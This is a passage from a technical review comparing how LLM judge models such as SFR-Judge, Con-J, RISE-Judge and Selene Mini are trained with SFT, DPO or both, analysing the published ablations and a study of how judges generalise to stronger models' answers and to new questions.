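An input can't provide a judgement pair if all 20 of its judgements are correct or all 20 are incorrect. Wang and colleagues don't say what they did with such inputs, but their description implies that they didn't use them at all, because the verdict-only and deduction pairs both start from judgement pairs. They also don't say how many pairs they took from an input with several correct and several incorrect judgements.

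The number of inputs lost depends on how often the teacher is right. If each judgement of an input has an independent chance p of being correct, the probability that n judgements are all correct or all incorrect is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

| Chance that one judgement is correct | All 20 agree with each other | All 8 agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | less than 0.001% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 17% |
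| 90% | 12% | 43% |
| 95% | 36% | 66% |
| 99% | 82% | 92% |

Sampling twenty times therefore keeps most of the moderately hard inputs. It loses those the teacher nearly always gets right and, because the formula is symmetrical, those it nearly always gets wrong. Some of the inputs it gets wrong will have faulty labels, so dropping them helps. Others will have correct labels that could have corrected a consistent error in the teacher's judgements.

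Discarding the easy inputs may hurt the smaller judges more, because a comparison that a 70-billion-parameter teacher gets right every time can still be hard for an 8-billion-parameter model. The filter selects inputs by how difficult they are for the teacher. This matches their difficulty for the judge only for the 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge, whose starting model is also the teacher.

Ye and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they trained Con-J. They sampled eight judgements from the model they were about to train. They also told the model that one answer was better and asked for a judgement favouring it, then did the same with the other answer. This produces a judgement pair for any input. They also counted a judgement with no clear verdict as incorrect, which SFR-Judge's developers don't mention doing.

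Removing the hints lowered Con-J's accuracy from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing, from 85.0% to 77.4% on mathematics and from 70.1% to 68.2% on code, though the drop on code was not statistically significant. This suggests the one-sided inputs are worth keeping, but the hints also increased the number of pairs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. SFR-Judge probably had less to gain from hints because it drew 20 samples. Hinted critiques also share a drawback with Prometheus 2's, which is that the model knows the conclusion before it starts to write.

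### The mix and the training run

The finished set has 680,000 pairs. At the stated ratio of 70:15:15, about 476,000 have critiques, 102,000 have only verdicts, and 102,000 are for response deduction.

Wang and colleagues filtered the set so that the labels were balanced within each task. In pairwise comparison, this also balances the incorrect verdicts, because every correct verdict for A is paired with an incorrect verdict for B. The same isn't true of ratings. If the teacher tends to be generous, most of its incorrect scores will be too high, even when the correct scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5. Training would then reduce the probability of high scores more than low ones. That could correct the teacher's generosity, but it could also make the judge too harsh. The paper doesn't report the distribution of rejected scores.

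They trained three judges on this set:

| Judge | Starting model |
|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| SFR-Judge 12B | NeMo-Instruct-12B |
| SFR-Judge 70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |

Each starting model was already instruction-tuned, and a frozen copy of it served as the reference model for DPO. Training combined DPO and SFT in a single run, with no separate round of SFT first. The SFT term applied to the preferred output of every pair, including the original answers in response deduction. The paper doesn't report β, the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, so another team couldn't reproduce the run exactly from its description.

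The 70-billion-parameter judge learns from correct and incorrect judgements written by its own starting model, and Wang and colleagues compare its training to one round of DPO with rejection sampling. The two smaller judges learn from the same data, so they see a larger model's mistakes, which may not be the ones they would make themselves. In an early experiment, the team had Llama 8B write the incorrect judgements, but the resulting judge was worse, so they used the 70-billion-parameter teacher to write both the correct and incorrect ones.

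### Gains over the starting models

How much the training helped depends on how well the starting model was prompted. With RewardBench's default prompt, the three starting models averaged only 53.2%, 48.2% and 65.5% on the seven pairwise benchmarks. With the prompts that Salesforce wrote for its judges, they did much better. The fairest comparison gives the same prompt to a model before and after training:

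| | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, one general prompt | 71.2% → 80.9% | 71.4% → 81.7% | 81.1% → 83.9% |
| Pairwise, a prompt for each benchmark | 71.3% → 80.9% | 71.8% → 81.5% | 80.8% → 84.3% |
| Pairwise, pros and cons of each answer first | 71.6% → 80.9% | 27.5% → 81.6% | 82.1% → 83.8% |
| Single rating (correlation) | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.67 → 0.76 |
| Yes/no classification | 82.4% → 85.4% | 78.7% → 84.1% | 83.6% → 85.6% |

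On pairwise comparisons, the two smaller judges gained about 10 percentage points and the largest gained 2 to 4. The 27.5% is an exception because NeMo often failed to produce its verdict in the required form when it had to list pros and cons first. Training fixed this. After training, the choice of prompt made a difference of at most half a point for any judge.

Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain at 70 billion parameters to the fact that the starting model was also the teacher. That makes sense, since the labels were the only thing it learned from that was stronger than itself. It also started about 10 points higher than the others, so it had less room to improve. These averages include two in-domain tests, Preference Bench and Feedback Bench, so gains on unfamiliar material may be smaller.

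In one respect, though, the accuracy figures understate the improvement, because reporting the better of the two answer orders hides inconsistency. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's consistency from 71.9% to 89.0%. If the model was equally accurate in both orders, its consistent accuracy rose from roughly 57% to roughly 75%. (This is approximate, because the consistency figures leave out RewardBench and one benchmark allows ties.)

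The judges also became better at resisting misleading answers. With a prompt written for the benchmark, the smallest judge scored 85.0% on EvalBiasBench, compared with 66.3% for its starting model. This test isn't fully independent either, because the training set includes OffsetBias, which comes from the same team as EvalBiasBench.

The smallest judge did worse than its starting model in one category, "empty reference" cases, where the user asks for a summary of an article, for example, but forgets to include the article. The judge should prefer an answer that asks for the missing text over one that invents its contents. The percentages imply 13 such cases. With the benchmark-specific prompt, the smallest judge got seven right and its starting model got nine. The gap was also two with each of the other prompts. A difference of two could easily be chance, but the 70-billion-parameter judge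 got only five of the 13 right, so the family does seem to be weak in this category. The 12-billion-parameter judge did improve on its starting model, which got only four right.

### With and without the critique

Since training included verdict-only pairs, users can ask SFR-Judge to skip the critique. Wang and colleagues measured how skipping it affects performance, using benchmark-specific prompts for the pairwise tests. Each entry shows the result with a critique, then without one.

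| | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 81.0%, 80.1% | 81.5%, 81.0% | 84.3%, 83.6% |
| Single rating (correlation) | 0.68, 0.58 | 0.70, 0.63 | 0.76, 0.67 |
| Yes/no classification | 85.4%, 85.0% | 84.1%, 84.0% | 85.6%, 85.6% |

The judge's accuracy falls by less than one percentage point in comparisons and classification, so a developer who only needs to know which of two answers is better can save nearly all the time the judge would spend writing.

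The loss is much larger for single ratings. Without a critique, the smallest judge's correlation falls to 0.58, close to the 0.56 its starting model reached with one. The largest judge's correlation falls to 0.67, the same as its starting model's. Both judges therefore lose about as much as they gained from training. Wang and colleagues suggest that single ratings need more reasoning because there is no second answer to compare with, and they cite studies in which people also found such ratings slower and harder.

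These results don't show how well a judge would perform if it were *trained* without critiques. SFR-Judge was trained on 476,000 pairs with critiques before this test, and some of what it learned may carry over when it gives verdicts without them.

### Training the judge further for one field

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the judge training helps with a new specialism. They made 12,500 answer pairs from RAGTruth, each with one answer that was faithful to the supplied documents and one that wasn't. They sampled critiques from the same teacher and trained both SFR-Judge 8B and its starting model with DPO, using four critique pairs for every verdict-only pair.

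ContextualJudgeBench has 2,000 pairwise comparisons of answers based on documents. The version that started from SFR-Judge scored 55.6% on it, compared with 45.2% for the best version that started from plain Llama and 55.3% for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

The 10-point gap suggests that the earlier training taught the judge something general that helped with later training. However, SFR-Judge's original training included RAGTruth as a yes/no task, which also gave it an advantage on this data. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run. If they chose it by benchmark score, both results are slightly too high.

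### Limits of the method

The method depends on labels, so a judge trained on older answers may need new labels as chatbots change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge itself could help produce them. This would save human work, but the next judge could learn the current judge's mistakes unless people check the labels.

"Direct Judgement Preference Optimization" tests SFR-Judge in English, although one of the training sources, SEAHORSE, is multilingual. The paper suggests reusing English annotations for other languages as future work. The judge is also slower than a scalar reward model when it writes a critique, and the paper leaves open whether the extra time generally brings a meaningful improvement. The results without critiques suggest that the extra time often doesn't help much with pairwise comparison.

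SFR-Judge assesses only complete answers, so its developers don't know how well it could guide a model partway through a solution. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* with FARE, a later family of judges that can also assess individual steps. Four of SFR-Judge's five authors worked on it. They trained FARE with SFT on judgements selected by rejection sampling, although the SFR-Judge paper had called SFT alone suboptimal. The starting models, data and tasks had all changed too, so this doesn't show that they had come to think SFT was better.

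## Developers' own tests of DPO against supervised fine-tuning

The SFR-Judge team called SFT alone suboptimal after comparing several versions of their own judge. The developers of two other judges, Con-J and RISE-Judge, ran similar comparisons, as did Atla, a company that builds evaluation models. In all four cases, a judge trained with both the DPO and SFT losses did better overall than one trained with SFT alone. But most of these tests don't show whether the improvement came from the DPO loss or from differences in the data.

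### SFR-Judge with parts of its training removed

Wang and colleagues trained four versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge and averaged their results on the benchmarks for each task.

| Training | Pairwise comparison | Yes/no classification | Single rating (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| SFT+DPO without verdict-only pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
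| SFT+DPO without response deduction | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Full SFT+DPO | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

SFT alone produced 0.11 of the total 0.13 improvement in single rating, but only 1.9 of the 9.6 points gained in pairwise comparison and 0.4 of the 3.0 points gained in classification.

One possible reason is that an incorrect verdict is less informative in single rating, where the score may be only one point off, than in pairwise comparison, where rejecting one response means the other is the right choice. Some of the SFT gain may also come from Feedback Bench, an in-domain test that is one of the six correlations averaged.

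Leaving out the verdict-only pairs lowered pairwise accuracy by 4.6 points, nearly half of the full recipe's improvement, although these pairs make up only 15% of the data. The smaller training set probably doesn't explain this drop, because leaving out the equally numerous response-deduction pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. The result supports the argument that long critiques weaken the training signal from the verdict. Leaving out the verdict-only pairs did not make ratings worse.

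The paper doesn't specify what the SFT-only judge was trained on, so it is unclear how much of the pairwise gain comes from DPO. If the judge was trained on the preferred outputs from all three kinds of pair, switching to SFT+DPO added 7.7 points. If it was trained only on correct critiques with their verdicts, it also lacked the verdict-only examples. The closest comparison would then be the SFT+DPO judge trained without verdict-only pairs, which scored just 3.1 points higher. The paper's background section slightly favours the second reading, because it describes SFT with rejection sampling and then says that the team found SFT alone suboptimal.

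Wang and colleagues also credit the SFT loss with helping make the judge well rounded, but their ablation doesn't include a judge trained with DPO alone, so it can't show what the SFT loss added.

The team reported the better result from the two answer orders, so the real pairwise gap could be larger than the table shows if the SFT-only judge was less consistent than the full one. The ablation doesn't include consistency figures.

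The team's early experiment with incorrect judgements by Llama 8B helps show what DPO learns from them. The correct judgements came from the 70-billion-parameter teacher in both versions.

| Source of incorrect judgements | Pairwise accuracy | Consistency | Classification | Single rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 70B teacher | 78.8% | 85.9% | 85.5% | 0.68 |
| Weaker 8B model | 77.6% | 80.7% | 84.5% | 0.67 |

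Pairs from a single model helped the judge more than pairs from two models, especially with consistency. They should have helped less if DPO mainly taught the judge to tell two writing styles apart. Wang and colleagues explain the result by saying that DPO benefits from pairs that are harder to tell apart.

### Con-J and its own mistakes

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J on judgements written by its own starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Each input could yield up to four judgement pairs from repeated sampling and one from hints about which answer to favour. *Think-J* (2025) presents a later judge whose offline version also combines SFT and DPO, but it uses a separate critic model to help construct the training samples.

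The main experiment used commercial datasets with about 120,000 answer pairs for creative writing, 50,000 for mathematics and 50,000 for code. One person labelled each pair and another checked the label. Ye and colleagues trained the full Con-J with DPO plus a tiny SFT term. For comparison, they trained an SFT version on the correct judgements only, and a scalar reward model on the same answer pairs.

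| Model | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| SFT only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Full Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |

The full Con-J judge beat the SFT version by 17.8 points on creative writing, 20.8 on mathematics and 6.6 on code, all statistically significant. Its lead over the scalar reward model was significant only on creative writing. The preprint's abstract describes these two models as comparable, but the conference version, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), states that Con-J outperforms the scalar model.

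The SFT version did poorly even though the scalar reward model learned a great deal from the same labels. One likely cause is that the model itself wrote the correct judgements, so SFT often trained it to write what it would have written anyway. The verdict was also a tiny part of each training example.

An SFT judge trained on verdicts without critiques would have been a useful comparison. SFT and DPO have nearly the same objective on such data, so SFT might have come much closer to DPO. For another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a version of Con-J without critiques, and it was about as accurate as the full judge on ordinary test data.

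Skywork-Critic offers some indirect support for this. Its 8-billion-parameter version used SFT on bare verdicts and scored 89.0% on RewardBench. The public version of Con-J, trained on version 0.1 of the Skywork answer pairs, scored 87.1%. The comparison shows that an SFT judge can be competitive, but not that SFT is better, because the two judges have different starting models and only partly overlapping data.

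#### The test with biased data

Ye and colleagues also tested whether Con-J would pick up a misleading pattern from its training data. They used mathematics questions where the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answers in a conversational style and the wrong ones in a formal style. In the other, it lengthened the correct answers by restating them. A model could then do well in training by judging style or length instead of the mathematics.

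The researchers varied the share of biased training examples and reversed the pattern in an adversarial test set. Con-J resisted the bias better than the scalar reward model. It also significantly outperformed the version of Con-J without critiques when more than 20% of the examples had the style bias, or more than 33% had the length bias.

These results support training a judge to write critiques. They don't show that DPO makes a judge more robust than SFT, because the experiment did not include an SFT version.

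#### Better verdicts, weaker links to the critiques

As Con-J's training set grew from 2,000 to 50,000 pairs, its verdicts became more accurate and GPT-4o rated its critiques as more correct. But the critiques became less consistent with the verdicts. Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the critiques because the labels cover only the verdicts.

In one of their examples, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line in five days. They average 350 metres a day for the first three days, so they must average 475 a day to finish the remaining 950. One answer gives 475 and the other gives 700. Con-J chose the correct answer, but its critique described the wrong one as accurate and the correct one as slightly simpler. The critique didn't mention the calculation error, which should have decided the choice.

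DPO can therefore improve the verdict without making the critique a reliable explanation of it. The experiment doesn't show whether SFT would avoid this problem.

### RISE-Judge and training in two stages

SFR-Judge and Con-J use both losses in one run. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* introduces RISE-Judge, which starts with SFT and then uses DPO on harder questions. Its developers, from Tsinghua University, China Telecom and another university, used this procedure for the 32-billion-parameter version:

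1. GPT-4o judges answer pairs in both orders, using varied instructions.
2. If GPT-4o chooses the correct answer both times, its judgement can go into the SFT set. The other inputs are kept for DPO.
3. Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, trains on 20,000 SFT examples. The data also contains some ordinary chat to preserve its general abilities.
4. The resulting judge writes six judgements for each of the harder inputs.
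5. The developers pair its correct judgements with its incorrect ones and train it on 20,000 such pairs, using DPO with an added SFT term.

The first stage is meant to teach the judge the format and a step-by-step way of reasoning before it learns from its own mistakes. The developers tested the contribution of each stage on RewardBench:

| Starting model | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
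| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SFT stage only | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DPO stage only | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SFT, then DPO | 92.7 |

Adding the DPO stage after SFT raised the score by 5.0 points. This is a fair measure of the whole stage but not of DPO alone, because the stage also introduced harder inputs and judgements written by the judge itself. A second round of SFT on the correct judgements from step 4 would have shown how much of the gain depended on the incorrect ones.

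The SFT stage may have contributed more than the 0.7-point difference between the first two rows. SFT started from a base model whose score the ablation doesn't include, while Alibaba had already instruction-tuned the untrained comparison model. DPO alone, applied to the Instruct model, produces most of the final result.

Even the "DPO stage only" version included an SFT term. The developers call its weight, α = 0.2, small. But the printed formula sums the SFT loss over all the tokens, so each token of the correct judgement gets an SFT weight of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the DPO weight on those tokens starts at 0.05, so the SFT term would start four times stronger than DPO. If the code averages the SFT loss over the tokens instead, the DPO weight would start at about 50 times the SFT weight for a 201-token judgement. It's hard to say how much of the second stage was DPO without knowing which version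 the code used.

The developers also found that more data generally helped in both stages, but increasing the DPO set from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs made no obvious difference.

They say that RISE-Judge needs only about 2% to 40% of the data that other methods use. On their own counts, its 40,000 examples amount to:

| Compared with | Examples | RISE-Judge's share |
|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-1 | 900,000 | 4% |
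| SFR-Judge 70B | 680,000 | 6% |
| Self-taught Evaluator | 100,000 | 40% |
| Con-J | 80,000 | 50% |

The 2% figure seems to count only one of the two training stages. RISE-Judge still used much less data than SFR-Judge 70B, and both scored 92.7 on RewardBench. However, RISE-Judge started from a stronger model (87.0, compared with 84.0 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct), and SFR-Judge's data also had to cover ratings and classification. The smaller 7B RISE-Judge needed 73,000 examples and scored 88.2, so its advantage over Con-J is modest in both data and accuracy.

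### Atla's company experiment

Atla compared SFT, DPO and a combined loss before choosing a method for its own judges. Andrei (2024) describes the results in a company blog post, *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator*. Andrei calls the combined loss RPO, or "relative preference optimization", and part of the description fits a method that compares outputs across related prompts. But Andrei also says that the loss essentially incorporates SFT and DPO, so the experiment probably used ordinary SFT+DPO.

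The first experiment trained a 70-billion-parameter judge with SFT alone. The judge improved on tests similar to its training data but fell below Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct overall on other tests. In a blind comparison of critiques, Atla's staff preferred the untrained model's in five of six tasks. The trained judge's critiques looked much like its training data, which the company took as a sign of overfitting. Atla did not train a DPO judge of this size, so the experiment can't show whether DPO would have avoided the problem.

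The second experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the three losses on two datasets. The combined loss had the highest average correlation on ratings, at 0.49 compared with 0.43 for SFT alone and DPO alone, and the highest RewardBench accuracy, at 82.0%. DPO alone did best on the PreferenceCollection test, at 98.9%, but the test has the same name as Prometheus 2's training set, so it was probably in-domain.

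The model trained with the combined loss scored slightly lower than the untrained model on BiGGen-Bench, a broad rating benchmark, but higher than the SFT model. The post gives only the winning scores on the pairwise tests, so the size of those advantages is unclear.

Atla also tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect judgements during training. SFT raised both, while the combined loss raised the probability of correct judgements and lowered that of incorrect ones. Pang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in mathematics.

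The company then used the combined loss for Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter judge. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) doesn't compare the three losses in its main text, but it gives more detail about the training. The developers used 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, with 70% critique pairs and 30% verdict-only pairs. They had a model write one critique defending the correct verdict and another defending an incorrect one. For ratings, they chose an incorrect score at least two points from the label, so that DPO wouldn't penalize scores that were almost right.

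The developers told the model to defend a given verdict, but its critique didn't match that verdict in 23.7% of the rejected judgements and 0.8% of the preferred ones. They removed the mismatched preferred judgements but apparently kept the mismatched rejected ones, so the judge could have learned partly from the mismatch during DPO instead of from mistakes about the answers. The finished judge contradicted itself in only about 0.1% of cases.

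Selene Mini scored 89.1% on RewardBench, 7 points higher than the combined-loss model in the blog post. Both were trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probably with the same loss. Better data seems the most likely reason for the gain, although the prompts and training settings may have changed too. If better data was the reason, data curation made as much difference here as the choice of loss did in the SFR-Judge ablation.

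### Noise, tuning and model size

The comparisons give only one result for each version, with no repeat runs using different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences could easily be noise. In the RISE-Judge ablation, the two-stage model beat the DPO-only model by 0.9 points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points if errors are independent and RewardBench's 2,985 items count equally. The 5-point gain from adding DPO after SFT is much too large to be explained by this sampling error.

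Response deduction raised SFR-Judge's average pairwise accuracy across seven benchmarks by 0.6 points. Four more correct choices among the 80 cases in EvalBiasBench would have raised that average by 0.7 points. Con-J's differences are much larger and passed significance tests, but those tests account only for the choice of test questions, not for how much the result would change if Ye and colleagues trained the judge again.

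Tuning the learning rate could make a bigger difference. The RISE-Judge team used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. Atla tried values for three settings of the combined loss and chose a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ for Selene Mini. An SFT judge trained at that rate would probably learn very little, so the comparison would favour DPO for reasons unrelated to its training on incorrect judgements. Ye and colleagues give one learning rate for Con-J, 9 × 10⁻⁶, and mention no separate tuning for its SFT version. The SFR-Judge paper gives no learning rates.

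DPO's advantage over SFT may also shrink in larger models. At 70 billion parameters, the full SFR-Judge recipe raised pairwise accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. DPO could beat SFT by 7.7 points at that size only if SFT made the model worse than it was before training. Atla's first experiment suggests that SFT can do this, but a developer who noticed the decline could train for less time or keep the original model.

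Some of the tests match the judges' training data more closely than others. Con-J's main tests came from the same commercial datasets as its training data, and two of SFR-Judge's 13 benchmarks were in-domain. RISE-Judge's ablation used only RewardBench, and much of the judge's training data came from the Skywork set, which seems to suit that benchmark particularly well. A close match affects the SFT versions too, so it doesn't automatically favour DPO. But Atla's DPO judge came first on PreferenceCollection and only tied with SFT on average ratings, so the ranking of the training losses can change with the test.

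## Experiments that hold the data fixed and change the objective

In several of the developers' tests, including the SFR-Judge ablation, the training data may have changed along with the loss. Singh and colleagues avoided this by training judges with SFT, DPO and SFT+DPO on the same inputs. To learn how quickly a judge goes out of date, they also tested each one on answers from stronger models and on unfamiliar questions. Several of the researchers did the work at Salesforce, which developed SFR-Judge.

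### How the shelf-life study works

The questions come from two datasets with checkable answers. DeepScaleR contains about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, psychology and philosophy. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the four weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the five strong ones 42% to 50% of the time.

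The weak models represent older chatbots and the strong models represent newer ones. Strength corresponds only loosely to age, because the weak Ministral-8B came out in October 2024, a month after the strong Qwen2.5-7B.

Each input to the judge contains a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, so the judge can't use differences in style between models. Singh and colleagues also left out answers by the model they would train as the judge, since models may favour their own writing. GPT-4o was the teacher, and the training set included only inputs that it had judged correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once.

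The three starting models were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. For DeepScaleR, each model was trained over three passes on either 70,000 examples with weak answers or 70,000 with strong ones. Testing used 2,500 pairs of each kind and measured consistent accuracy, on which random guessing scores 25%.

Singh and colleagues tried four learning rates for SFT and kept the one that did best on the test sets. For DPO they used one standard learning rate and β = 0.1, so any advantage from tuning would have gone to SFT.

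### Which loss makes the better judge

The paper focuses on how accuracy changes between test sets, but its appendix also gives the accuracies themselves. The table shows results on new DeepScaleR questions for judges trained and tested on the same kind of answers.

| Starting model | Answers | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 30.8% | 46.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
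| | Strong | 27.8% | 42.2% | 40.9% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 33.8% | 45.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| | Strong | 29.1% | 43.9% | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 40.8% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| | Strong | 38.0% | 47.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |

SFT+DPO beat SFT in every row, by 11 to 24 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence so far that a judge can learn something from incorrect judgements that it doesn't learn from correct ones alone. The inputs were the same, and Singh and colleagues don't describe using verdict-only pairs, the type of data behind much of SFR-Judge's improvement. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, which is about 1 point for each accuracy. However, each judge comes from a single training run.

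DPO alone was less reliable. It beat SFT by 10 to 22 points with the two Mistral models but did worse than SFT with Llama. Adding the SFT term raised the Llama judges' accuracy by 18 to 19 points, compared with 0.3 to 2.9 points for the others. This would fit with DPO having made sound judgements less probable in Llama and the SFT term having prevented it. But Singh and colleagues don't report these probabilities, so a poor learning rate for Llama could also explain the result.

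In this experiment, DPO's advantage was larger for the 24-billion-parameter judge, Mistral-24B, than for either of the smaller ones, so it did not shrink with size. This may be partly because Mistral-24B learned from GPT-4o, whereas the largest SFR-Judge learned from its own starting model.

As with Con-J, there is no SFT judge trained on bare verdicts, so part of DPO's advantage may come from a stronger signal for the verdict.

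### Judging answers from stronger models

Singh and colleagues define four measures of how a change in the answers affects a judge. A is consistent accuracy, and its subscript shows whether the answers being judged are weak or strong. J is a judge, and its subscript shows whether it was trained on weak or strong answers.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | $A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ | How does an old judge do on new answers, compared with old ones? |
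| RefreshAdvantage | $A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ | How much does retraining help on new answers? |
| BackCompatibility | $A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ | What does retraining do to accuracy on old answers? |
| CompatibilityShift | $A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})$ | How does a retrained judge do on old answers, compared with new ones? |

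For example, when Mistral-24B was trained with DPO, the judge trained on weak answers scored 68.6% on weak answers and 65.4% on strong ones, so its FutureProof value is −3.2. The judge trained on strong answers scored 69.7% on strong answers, so the RefreshAdvantage is 4.4 after rounding. CompatibilityShift adds no new information because it equals BackCompatibility minus both FutureProof and RefreshAdvantage.

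These are the DeepScaleR results on new questions, in percentage points:

| Starting model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| | SFT+DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
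| | SFT+DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| | SFT+DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training methods don't produce judges that generalise to more capable models.

However, the untrained models also did worse on strong answers, by 3.0 points for Llama, 4.7 for Ministral and 2.7 for Mistral-24B. Their average drop of 3.5 points almost matches the trained judges' 3.6, so the trained judges' average lead barely changed. Strong models' mistakes are probably harder to spot, even though the weak and strong test sets use the same questions. The comparison is rough because the two smaller untrained models score close to chance, so their scores can't drop much further.

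The gain from retraining is better evidence that old data limits a judge. Both judges in that comparison are tested on the same pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs can't explain the gain. Retraining on strong answers added 4.3 to 7.0 points with DPO and 4.0 to 7.6 with SFT+DPO. With SFT alone it added only 0.3 to 2.0 points, which could be noise.

Part of this difference follows from how little the judges had initially learned from SFT. Retraining increased the Ministral judge's lead over its untrained model by 16% with SFT and 17% with DPO, and the Mistral-24B judge's lead by 13% and 16%. The exception was the Llama judge trained with DPO, whose small lead of 6 points more than doubled.

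Singh and colleagues also write that larger judges benefit more from retraining with DPO, citing a gain of 7.6 points for Mistral-24B against 4.3 for Ministral-8B. The 7.6 is a mistake, as it is Ministral-8B's gain with SFT+DPO. Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points with DPO, according to both their figure and the raw accuracies (69.73 − 65.36 = 4.37). On DeepScaleR, then, the two models gained almost the same amount with DPO, and the smaller one gained more with SFT+DPO.

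Retrained judges still handled weak answers fairly well. Their accuracy was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on weak answers. A developer can therefore replace an old judge with a retrained one and lose little accuracy on weak answers, although scores from before and after the change may not be exactly comparable.

### Judging new questions

For each judge, Singh and colleagues made one test set from questions in its training data and another from new questions. Both contain new answers. The change in accuracy is

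$$\text{QuestionGen}_t = A_{t,\text{unseen}}(J_t) - A_{t,\text{seen}}(J_t)$$

where t is the kind of answer, weak or strong, used in both training and testing. The DeepScaleR results are:

| Starting model | Answers | SFT | DPO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | −2.1 | −4.5 | −4.9 |
| | Strong | −4.2 | −2.8 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | −2.1 | −4.6 | −4.7 |
| | Strong | +0.6 | −5.5 | −6.4 |
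| Mistral-24B | Weak | −4.7 | −8.0 | −5.5 |
| | Strong | −2.4 | −9.4 | −10.2 |

SFT lost least in five of the six rows, and Singh and colleagues say it enables the best generalisation. But a small loss can also mean that the judge learned little in training. A fairer test is how much of a judge's improvement over the untrained model remains on new questions. The next table averages this improvement over the six cases.

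| Training | Gain on training questions | Gain on new questions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 12.2 | 85% |
| DPO | 27.8 | 22.3 | 80% |
| SFT+DPO | 35.6 | 29.6 | 83% |

By this measure the three methods generalise about equally well. SFT's share ranges from 60% to 101% in the individual cases, so its lead of 2 to 5 points means little. SFT loses less accuracy on new questions mostly because it was less accurate on the training questions. On new questions, the Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO on strong answers was still 22 points more accurate than the one trained with SFT.

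The drops in performance are real for all three methods, because the untrained models did almost equally well on both sets of questions. One likely reason is that a judge trained on several solutions to a problem, with critiques that identify the right one, remembers the final answer and looks for it. This helps a developer who will reuse the same questions, but it is not a general skill at checking mathematics.

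### The same tests on MMLU-Pro

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro with the two Mistral models, using 10,000 training examples and ten passes. DPO again made much better judges than SFT. Trained and tested on strong answers, the Ministral judges scored 34.9% with SFT, 45.8% with DPO and 47.1% with SFT+DPO. The Mistral-24B judges scored 44.0%, 55.8% and 57.3%.

The shelf-life effects were smaller. Judges trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, while the untrained models lost 1.3 and 1.4. Retraining added 1.3 and 2.0 points with SFT, 2.3 and 3.0 with DPO, and 3.2 and 4.4 with SFT+DPO. Mistral-24B had the larger gain each time. On new questions, the judges kept 87% to 90% of their improvement, regardless of the training objective.

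Singh and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to the subject, since MMLU-Pro tests knowledge more than long reasoning. The training set was also only a seventh as large, so the judges had less material to specialise in.

### Continuing to train an old judge

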